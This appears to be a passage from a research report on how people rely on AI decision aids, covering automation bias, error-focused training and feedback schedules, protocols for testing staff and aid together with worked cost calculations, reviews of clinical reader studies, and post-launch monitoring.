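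The fake reviews show why a warning may not be enough. A review is either genuine or fake, so someone who knows that the aid is right 20% of the time can be right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. Yet the descriptions did not significantly improve people's accuracy on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know whether to overrule the aid. A better description would include instructions, such as "The aid often misses bleeds in scans taken after surgery. Read these scans in full before looking at its output."

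In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on how people handle wrong answers from AI. They consider descriptions of specific weaknesses more promising than general warnings. In one study they cover, a reminder that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice, although a general warning did help in Matzen and colleagues' letter task. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for specific descriptions is limited, but their summary still overstates it by crediting Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions with improvements in all three tasks.

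### How people react to visible errors

All these methods draw attention to the aid's errors, which might put people off using it even when it is right. This would be an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make even a small mistake, and to judge it more harshly than one would a human adviser.

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment supports only part of this idea. A mixed record hurt the language model far more than it hurt the human advisers, but only lowered it to roughly their level (55% against 45%).

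Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how seeing an AI tool's errors affects what people will pay to use it. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. They then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

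| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column shows the reward multiplied by the tool's success rate, which is what someone indifferent to risk would bid if she expected that rate to continue. By this standard, four extra errors should have lowered bids by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill. Still, the results look more like general caution than a sudden loss of trust after an error.

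Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, but the average bids, 23 and 25 cents, did not differ significantly. People may therefore keep using an aid that fails on an easy case, at least in a low-stakes task where they also see it succeed.

Showing how an aid works can also expose errors that people would not otherwise notice. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, asked 41 online participants to write about an emotional experience while a system rated how positive or negative the text was. Some saw only the overall rating, while others also saw individual words coloured by the emotion the system associated with them.

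When the overall rating differed greatly from the writer's own view, people who saw the colours judged the system more accurate than people who didn't. The colours seemed to reassure them that the system worked in an understandable way. When the rating matched the writer's view, people who saw the colours judged the system less accurate, because they focused on individual mistakes. For example, one participant had written that she was "not thrilled", and the system treated "thrilled" as very positive.

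The study measured opinions of the system rather than decisions, and little was at stake. A lower opinion could also be justified, since a system that ignores the word "not" will sometimes get the overall rating wrong. It seems sensible to show users of a decision aid the errors that should change what they do, and to leave developers to handle internal errors that don't affect the output.

### A training and feedback schedule

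Training should concentrate on the errors that remain in final decisions. In the 1,000-case example, if a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 49, the 8 false alarms the reviewer accepts cost 8, the 2 misses she overlooks cost 98, and the 3 correct flags she dismisses cost 147. Most of her practice cases should be misses and correct flags that look doubtful, with a few false alarms for contrast. If she practised only on the aid's errors, she might start dismissing even more correct flags.

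Live feedback can't show reviewers enough of the aid's misses to teach them where it fails. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a week would see a miss about once every ten weeks, even if someone followed up every unflagged case. Practice sessions every three months could show her ten misses each.

| When | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Give local rates of misses and false alarms, with two or three descriptions of where each occurs and what to do | Direct but weak: descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy over the aid alone |
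| Before first use | Practise on cases from each weak area, mixed with cases the aid gets right, and repeat the lessons that the user got wrong | Direct but mixed: half of learners found the rules, with no clear overall gain |
| During ordinary work | Give the correct answer soon after the decision, including for a sample of unflagged cases | Direct for immediate feedback on quiz questions |
| Every three months | Practise on misses and doubtful correct flags | Inferred from how rare misses are |
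| Before an update or a new threshold | Run both versions on the same local cases, and count new misses and new false alarms separately | Direct, from a game, for the harm that new errors do |
| When the update starts | Practise on the new weak areas, and withdraw warnings that no longer apply | Inferred |

How much retraining an update needs depends on how the new version's errors differ from the old one's. If the new version only removes errors, a short notice is enough, but it should list the old warnings that no longer apply, or staff will keep checking those cases needlessly. If the new version misses cases that staff have learned to leave to the aid, staff should practise on those cases before it goes live. Feedback should also be more frequent in the first weeks after an update, because performance in the assembly-line game stabilised again once workers had learned the new boundary.

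The direct evidence comes from students and online workers doing quizzes, games and simple classification tasks, and professionals may respond differently. An organisation can check this by training staff in stages, in random order, and comparing how many of the aid's errors trained and not-yet-trained staff correct.

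## Testing the person and the aid together

An organisation about to adopt an aid needs to know how many misses and false alarms will remain in its final decisions, and whether its staff would do better without the aid. Testing the aid alone can't show this. A single average result for people using the aid can't show it either, because people handle correct outputs, misses and false alarms so differently.

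### A test protocol

1. Before anyone sees any data, write down the cost ratio, the largest number of misses the organisation would accept, and the result that would stop the launch.
2. Collect local cases with diagnoses or outcomes that the aid did not influence.
3. Run the aid on these cases and sort them into correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct silences. Include plenty of each, although misses are rare in ordinary work.
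4. Ask the people who will use the aid to decide the same cases with and without it, under the time limits and interruptions of their usual work.
5. Report team errors separately for each of the four groups.
6. Multiply each error rate by the number of such cases in ordinary work and by the cost of the error, then add up the results.

Evaluators commonly carry out step 4 in one of two ways. They can have each person judge every case twice, several weeks apart, with half of the people starting with the aid and half without it. Or they can randomly assign people to work with or without the aid, as Jabbour and colleagues did to compare showing predictions with withholding them. The first method needs fewer people because it compares each person's judgments with and without the aid, but people may remember some cases.

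A cheaper method is to ask for a judgement just before showing the aid's output. But someone who has already committed to an answer may treat the output differently, so this method suits an aid that staff will see at work only after making their own judgement.

### Higher accuracy at a higher cost

Suppose a hospital tests the aid from the 1,000-case example at its highest threshold, where it catches 12 of the 20 cases with the condition, misses 8 and raises 10 false alarms. For each of the four groups, the staff make 100 decisions with the aid and 100 without it. The error rates are invented.

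| Aid's output | Cases per 1,000 in ordinary work | Staff errors without the aid | Staff errors with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 12 | 10% | 5% |
| Miss | 8 | 30% | 60% |
| False alarm | 10 | 20% | 50% |
| Correct silence | 970 | 5% | 1% |

In the test, where all four groups are the same size, staff are right in 84% of decisions without the aid and 71% with it. When each group counts in proportion to how often it occurs in ordinary work, staff are right more often with the aid than without it.

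| Per 1,000 ordinary cases | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| False alarms | 50.5 | 14.7 |
| Accuracy | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| Cost, if a miss costs 49 false alarms | 227 | 279 |

Accuracy improves because staff raise far fewer false alarms among the 970 cases that the aid correctly leaves unflagged. But they also overlook more of the 8 cases that the aid misses, and the expected cost rises by 23%. The aid prevents about 36 false alarms and adds 1.8 misses, so it is worth using only if a miss costs less than about 20 times as much as a false alarm. The hospital could try a lower threshold, but it would have to repeat the test, because staff may respond differently if the aid makes a different mix of errors.

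### Choosing the measures

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people follow AI advice. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions. Eight measured how often people agreed with the aid, and eight measured how often they changed their answer after seeing its advice.

How often a reviewer agrees with an aid is easy to record but hard to interpret, because reviewers with the same agreement rate can differ in accuracy. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two reviewers each agree with it 80 times. One rejects the 20 wrong outputs and gets every case right, while the other rejects 20 correct outputs and gets only 60 cases right.

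Many studies count over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), but these measures don't show whether the aid caused the error. Someone who wrongly decided that a scan was normal before seeing that the aid had not flagged it would count as over-reliant even if the aid had no effect on her. Ten of the studies avoided this problem by looking only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the aid's, as von Felten and colleagues did in their study of dengue diagnosis.

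These measures help explain why a team makes errors, but each can combine misses and false alarms, so an evaluator should calculate each one separately for cases with and without the condition. The decision to adopt the aid should depend on the expected cost, but the evaluator should also report the number of misses in case the cost ratio is wrong.

Users' opinions of an aid are a poor substitute for measuring its effects. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. A hospital that wants to know whether an aid saves time should measure how long readings take with and without it.

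A hospital can also learn little about its own staff from most of the experiments in the review. Twenty of the 22 used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated aid. Studies of professionals reading real images come closer to the protocol, but none of those described below follows all of it.

### False alarms on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues tested a commercial aid that marks possible aneurysms, bulges in brain arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists in Munich each read 20 scans twice, once with the aid and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In each session they used the aid for half of the scans. The aid had raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans. On the other ten, it had correctly marked an aneurysm and raised no false alarms.

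For each false alarm, the researchers compared the same radiologist's ratings of that artery with and without the mark. The table shows how often radiologists rated an aneurysm as certainly absent.

| Radiologists | Without the aid | With the false alarm visible |
|---|---|---|
| Three with under a year of neuroradiology | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 23.3% (7 of 30) |
| Three certified radiologists | 60.0% (18 of 30) | 46.7% (14 of 30) |
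| Three certified neuroradiologists | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 63.3% (19 of 30) |

The false alarms also led the least experienced group to recommend more follow-up MRIs, for 21 of the 30 false findings with the aid and 9 without it. The change in the middle group's ratings was not statistically significant. Experience seems to have protected the neuroradiologists, but there were only three of them.

The same aid raised the inexperienced readers' sensitivity for aneurysms from 69% to 100%. In the test, it led to 11 more detections across the three of them and 12 more needless MRI recommendations, which looks like an excellent trade-off.

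That trade-off depends on the proportion of scans that show an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence of aneurysms at about 2%. If the aid raises a false alarm on one in five scans without an aneurysm, and inexperienced readers respond as they did in the test, then in 1,000 ordinary scans they would find about 6 more aneurysms and recommend about 78 more needless MRIs, or 13 for each extra aneurysm. The aid may still be worth using at that rate, but the rate is about twelve times the one calculated from the test's own totals.

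The study can't show what happens when the aid misses an aneurysm, because the researchers selected no such cases. This matters because many of the radiologists assumed the maker had designed the aid to miss very little and weren't worried about its misses. Before the first session, the researchers had also shown them five sample cases, all with correct marks and chosen partly to build trust.

Two radiologists said they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up a mark even if they doubted it. A test that records only the diagnosis would miss this extra follow-up, so evaluators should also ask what each person would do next.

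### An aid that misses more than its users do

In dentistry, an aid with very few false alarms seems to have made experienced users miss more decay. Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, asked 18 people in Amsterdam to look for early decay on 369 tooth surfaces, first without the aid and then with it at least four weeks later. Three senior dental radiologists had agreed on the correct answers, with decay on 152 of the surfaces.

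| | Sensitivity without the aid | Sensitivity with the aid | Specificity without the aid | Specificity with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six students | 59% | 60% | 95% | 97% |
| Six dentists | 72% | 64% | 92% | 97% |
| Six dental radiologists | 78% | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| Aid alone | 55% | – | 99% | – |

With the aid, dentists and radiologists made errors more like the aid's, with more misses and fewer false alarms. They may have taken an unmarked surface to mean the tooth was sound. Everyone became more confident with the aid, even in wrong answers.

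Whether the aid improved the dentists' decisions depends on how common decay is and how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. On these X-rays, each dentist made about 12 more misses and 11 fewer false alarms with the aid, which was an improvement only if a miss was at least slightly less harmful than a false alarm. If only 10% of surfaces had decay, the same error rates would mean 8 more misses and 45 fewer false alarms per 1,000 surfaces. Accuracy would rise from 90.0% to 93.7%, and the aid would be worth using if a miss was less than 5.6 times as harmful as a false alarm.

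For early decay, a false alarm may well be worse than a miss. The senior radiologists recommended only monitoring for 87 of the 96 lesions confined to the enamel, so finding one of these at the next visit instead may do little harm, while a false alarm could lead a dentist to drill a healthy tooth. Misses would matter more for the deeper lesions, most of which needed a filling, so an evaluator should count misses separately for each depth.

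The evidence for the shift is modest. Each group had six people, so the estimates are imprecise. The study's main analysis, which scored how accurately people judged the depth of decay, found no significant change for dentists or radiologists. Everyone also worked without the aid first, so practice or a change in how carefully they worked could explain some of the difference.

### Incomplete counts of the aid's errors

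In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest improvements in this literature. Thirteen American physicians examined 750 ultrasound images, a third of them abnormal, with and without an aid that checks for eight signs of abnormal development. With the aid, sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5%, specificity rose from 80.7% to 87.9%, and the average time per image fell from 40 to 23 seconds.

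Some of this improvement may have come from knowing what to look for. The researchers did not tell the physicians which eight signs counted, but the aid displayed a verdict on each sign relevant to the view, which reminded them to consider those signs. Giving physicians a blank checklist in the unaided session would have separated the benefit of the reminder from the benefit of the verdicts. Sonio, the company that makes the aid, is among the authors' listed affiliations.

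The study reports what physicians did when the aid was wrong, as the protocol requires, but some of the figures are inconsistent. The aid disagreed with the reference answer in 12% of cases. Morisset and colleagues describe 26% of these disagreements as misses and 64% as false alarms, which leaves 10% unexplained. They report that physicians followed the aid in 70% of its misses and corrected the other 30%. For false alarms, they report that physicians followed the aid in 76% and did not follow it in 30%, which adds up to 106%. Elsewhere they give the share corrected as 23% and 24%, of which only 24% is consistent with 76%.

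Even with this uncertainty, professionals seem to have corrected between a quarter and a third of the aid's errors. The figures don't show how many of the uncorrected errors the aid caused, because there is no breakdown of how the same physicians judged the same images without it. If they also overlooked 70% of the aid's misses when working alone, the aid's failure to flag them did no harm, but if they overlooked only 40%, it did a great deal of harm.

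Incomplete reporting in individual studies limits reviews that combine them. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, reviewed seven studies of aids that mark lung nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous, on CT scans. They could combine sensitivity results from only three. Across those three, sensitivity was 1.39 times as high with an aid, a gain of about 14 percentage points. Of the five studies that reported false alarms per scan, the number rose by between 0.05 and 1.86 in four and fell slightly in the fifth. Singh and colleagues did not average these results because most of the studies omitted the necessary statistics and the studies differed too much.

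The benefit is therefore measured as a share of nodules found and the harm as false alarms per scan, so comparing them requires knowing how many nodules a typical scan contains. With three nodules per scan, within the range in most of the studies, the aids would find 0.42 more nodules per scan. Where false alarms rose, there would be between 0.1 and 4.4 extra false alarms for each additional nodule. In a screening programme that averaged 0.3 nodules per scan, the range would be about 1 to 44. Many of the extra nodules would be harmless, so there would be even more false alarms per additional cancer found.

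### Good, mediocre and poor output

An evaluator can measure how people respond as the aid gets gradually worse, instead of sorting its outputs into right and wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant rated their concern, from 0 to 10, about each of ten patients from past intensive-care records. Everyone saw the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the aid's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

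The researchers measured performance by how much more concerned people were about patients who had an emergency than about those who did not. In their own article for AI Frontiers, they report that people performed 53% to 67% better with the aid than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding notes to the prediction made no significant difference, and notes alone had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker.

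A fall of more than 100% is possible because the difference in concern can reverse. Suppose that unaided nurses rate their concern 3 points higher, on average, for emergencies than for other patients. An improvement of 60% widens the difference to 4.8 points, and a fall of 120% reduces it to −0.6 points, meaning that nurses are more concerned about the patients who are safe.

An average can hide this. If nine in ten predictions were of the best kind and one in ten of the worst, the average difference would be about 4.3 points, or 42% better than without the aid. A hospital that saw only this figure would not know that the nurses' concern was in the wrong direction for a tenth of its patients.

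The aid did badly on some cases that unaided nurses found easy. When nurses used the aid, they tended to follow its wrong predictions even on those cases. An organisation therefore can't assume that people and an aid with different strengths will correct each other's errors.

Ten cases are too few to show how often such failures would occur in a hospital, and the results mainly describe students because only 12 participants were licensed nurses. The results are still good evidence for the two minimum requirements in Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), evaluating people and the aid together and covering the full range of the aid's output, from strong to weak.

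Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires less than this. It says that people overseeing a high-risk system, as the Act defines it, must be able to stay aware of automation bias and override the system's output. AI Frontiers criticises Article 14 for calling for human oversight without examining how AI affects people's decisions. A company could warn users about automation bias and give them an override button without finding out how many of the aid's errors those users catch.

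### A test in which the aid is always right

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) studied 231 doctors working in emergency departments in Türkiye. Each looked at 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The doctors first said whether they suspected one, then saw the aid's output and said whether they would order a CT scan. On the five X-rays where the collapse was hard to see, doctors initially answered "no" 339 times. In 211 of those cases (62.2%), they said they would order a CT after the aid marked the collapse.

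This is useful evidence that a correct flag can correct a missed diagnosis. But every output in the study was right, because the researchers excluded X-rays that the aid had misread. They acknowledge that the study does not test how doctors behave when the aid is wrong. Yet they also conclude that flags do not lead doctors to raise false alarms, because CT orders for healthy patients rose only slightly. The study can't support that conclusion, since no healthy patient's X-ray was flagged. A doctor who follows correct flags 62% of the time might follow wrong ones just as often.

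The main measure also makes the benefit look larger than it was. The researchers counted a collapse as "captured" if the doctor had suspected it at first or ordered a CT after seeing the aid's output. By this definition, the capture rate could never fall, even if the aid led a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. The rate rose from 54.8% to 85.0% for the subtle cases, but 138 of the 349 additional captures came from doctors who had been unsure and had already said they would order a CT. Counting every case where the doctor initially wanted a CT as captured raises the starting rate to 70.6% and cuts the gain from 30 percentage points to 14.

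### How many cases a test needs

The most important figure, the share of the aid's misses that staff also overlook, is often the hardest to measure. In the worked example it was 60%, and estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 independent decisions on cases that the aid missed. At the highest threshold the aid misses 8 cases per 1,000, so a random sample would need about 11,500 cases to include 92 misses. At the middle threshold, with 2 misses per 1,000, it would need 46,000. Choosing cases that the aid is known to miss avoids the need for such large samples.

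The number also depends on the size of the change the organisation wants to detect. The organisation would need about 40 independent decisions with the aid and 40 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% in the share of the aid's misses that staff overlook. For a rise from 30% to 40%, it would need about 350 of each.

Decisions are independent only if they come from different people and different cases. Ten radiologists who each read the same ten scans make 100 decisions, but if one scan is very hard, most of them will get it wrong. If the correlation between their errors on the same scan is 0.3, the 100 decisions carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from about 10 points to 18. Singh and colleagues could not adjust for this correlation in their lung-nodule analysis because the original studies had not published the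 necessary data. They warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

Using 50 scans with two readers each would reduce the margin to about 11 points, but an evaluator would learn little about how readers differ. Experience mattered so much in the aneurysm study that results from two senior radiologists could badly mislead a hospital with many junior ones. The evaluator should therefore add both readers and cases, and use a statistical model that accounts for repeated readings by the same person and of the same case.

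### Artificially high error rates

A drawback of including many of the aid's errors in a test is that people may notice how often it is wrong. In the worked example, half of the cases the aid doesn't flag in the test are misses, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary work. Staff who notice will search unflagged cases more carefully than they normally would. In one of Matzen and colleagues' letter experiments, people rejected a larger share of the aid's false alarms when the aid was often wrong.

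Morisset and colleagues say that the many abnormal images in their test do not affect sensitivity or specificity. This is true only if people judge each image as they would at work. People who see an abnormality in one in three images may expect to find one, and so look harder or report weaker signs.

The evaluator can hide the aid's errors by adding more ordinary cases. For example, in a set with 40 of the aid's misses and 760 correct silences, 5% of the silences would be wrong. At two minutes a case, reading the set once would take about 27 hours, so several people would have to share the work over some weeks. Nobody should learn during the test which outputs were wrong, because that would train people to expect errors.

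The hospital can also run the test at two error rates, with a different group of staff for each. If staff find 60% of the aid's misses when it is wrong about 25% of the cases it doesn't flag, and 45% when it is wrong about 5% of them, the hospital should expect staff to find fewer than 45% in ordinary work. It should then use a figure below 45% in the cost calculation and check whether the aid is still worth using.

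### Monitoring after launch

No test includes every kind of case, and staff, patients and software change. AI Frontiers warns against relying on patches for the errors a test reveals, since other errors will remain and a patch can create new ones. If the developer adjusts the aid until it handles the test cases, those cases can no longer show how it handles unfamiliar ones. The organisation should keep some cases that the developer never sees and repeat the test with them after each update.

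Some changes show up quickly in ordinary records. At the middle threshold in the 1,000-case example, a hospital with 1,000 cases a month would expect about 116 flags, with random variation usually between 96 and 136. If an update raised the count to 150, the hospital would notice within a month. It can also track how long staff spend on each flag and how many flags they accept.

When staff accept a larger share of the aid's flags, the aid may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking. To tell these apart, the hospital needs an independent review of a random sample of accepted flags.

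An increase in misses takes much longer to detect. Suppose the aid's misses doubled from 2 to 4 per 1,000 cases. Even a hospital that learned the outcome of every case could not be sure of the increase after one month, because at the old rate about one month in seven would have four or more misses by chance. Random audits of unflagged cases find only some of these misses, so the hospital should pool the results over many months and investigate each serious miss without waiting for a trend.

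Records from after the launch also no longer show what people would decide without the aid. Where it is safe, the hospital can withhold the aid's output on a small random share of cases, such as 2%, and compare final decisions on those cases with the rest. This would show whether the aid still reduces the expected cost and whether people are getting worse at working without it. But at 1,000 cases a month, 2% gives only 240 unaided cases a year, and about five of those would have the condition. That is too few to measure misses, so several hospitals would have to combine their results, or each could repeat the test with selected cases once a year.
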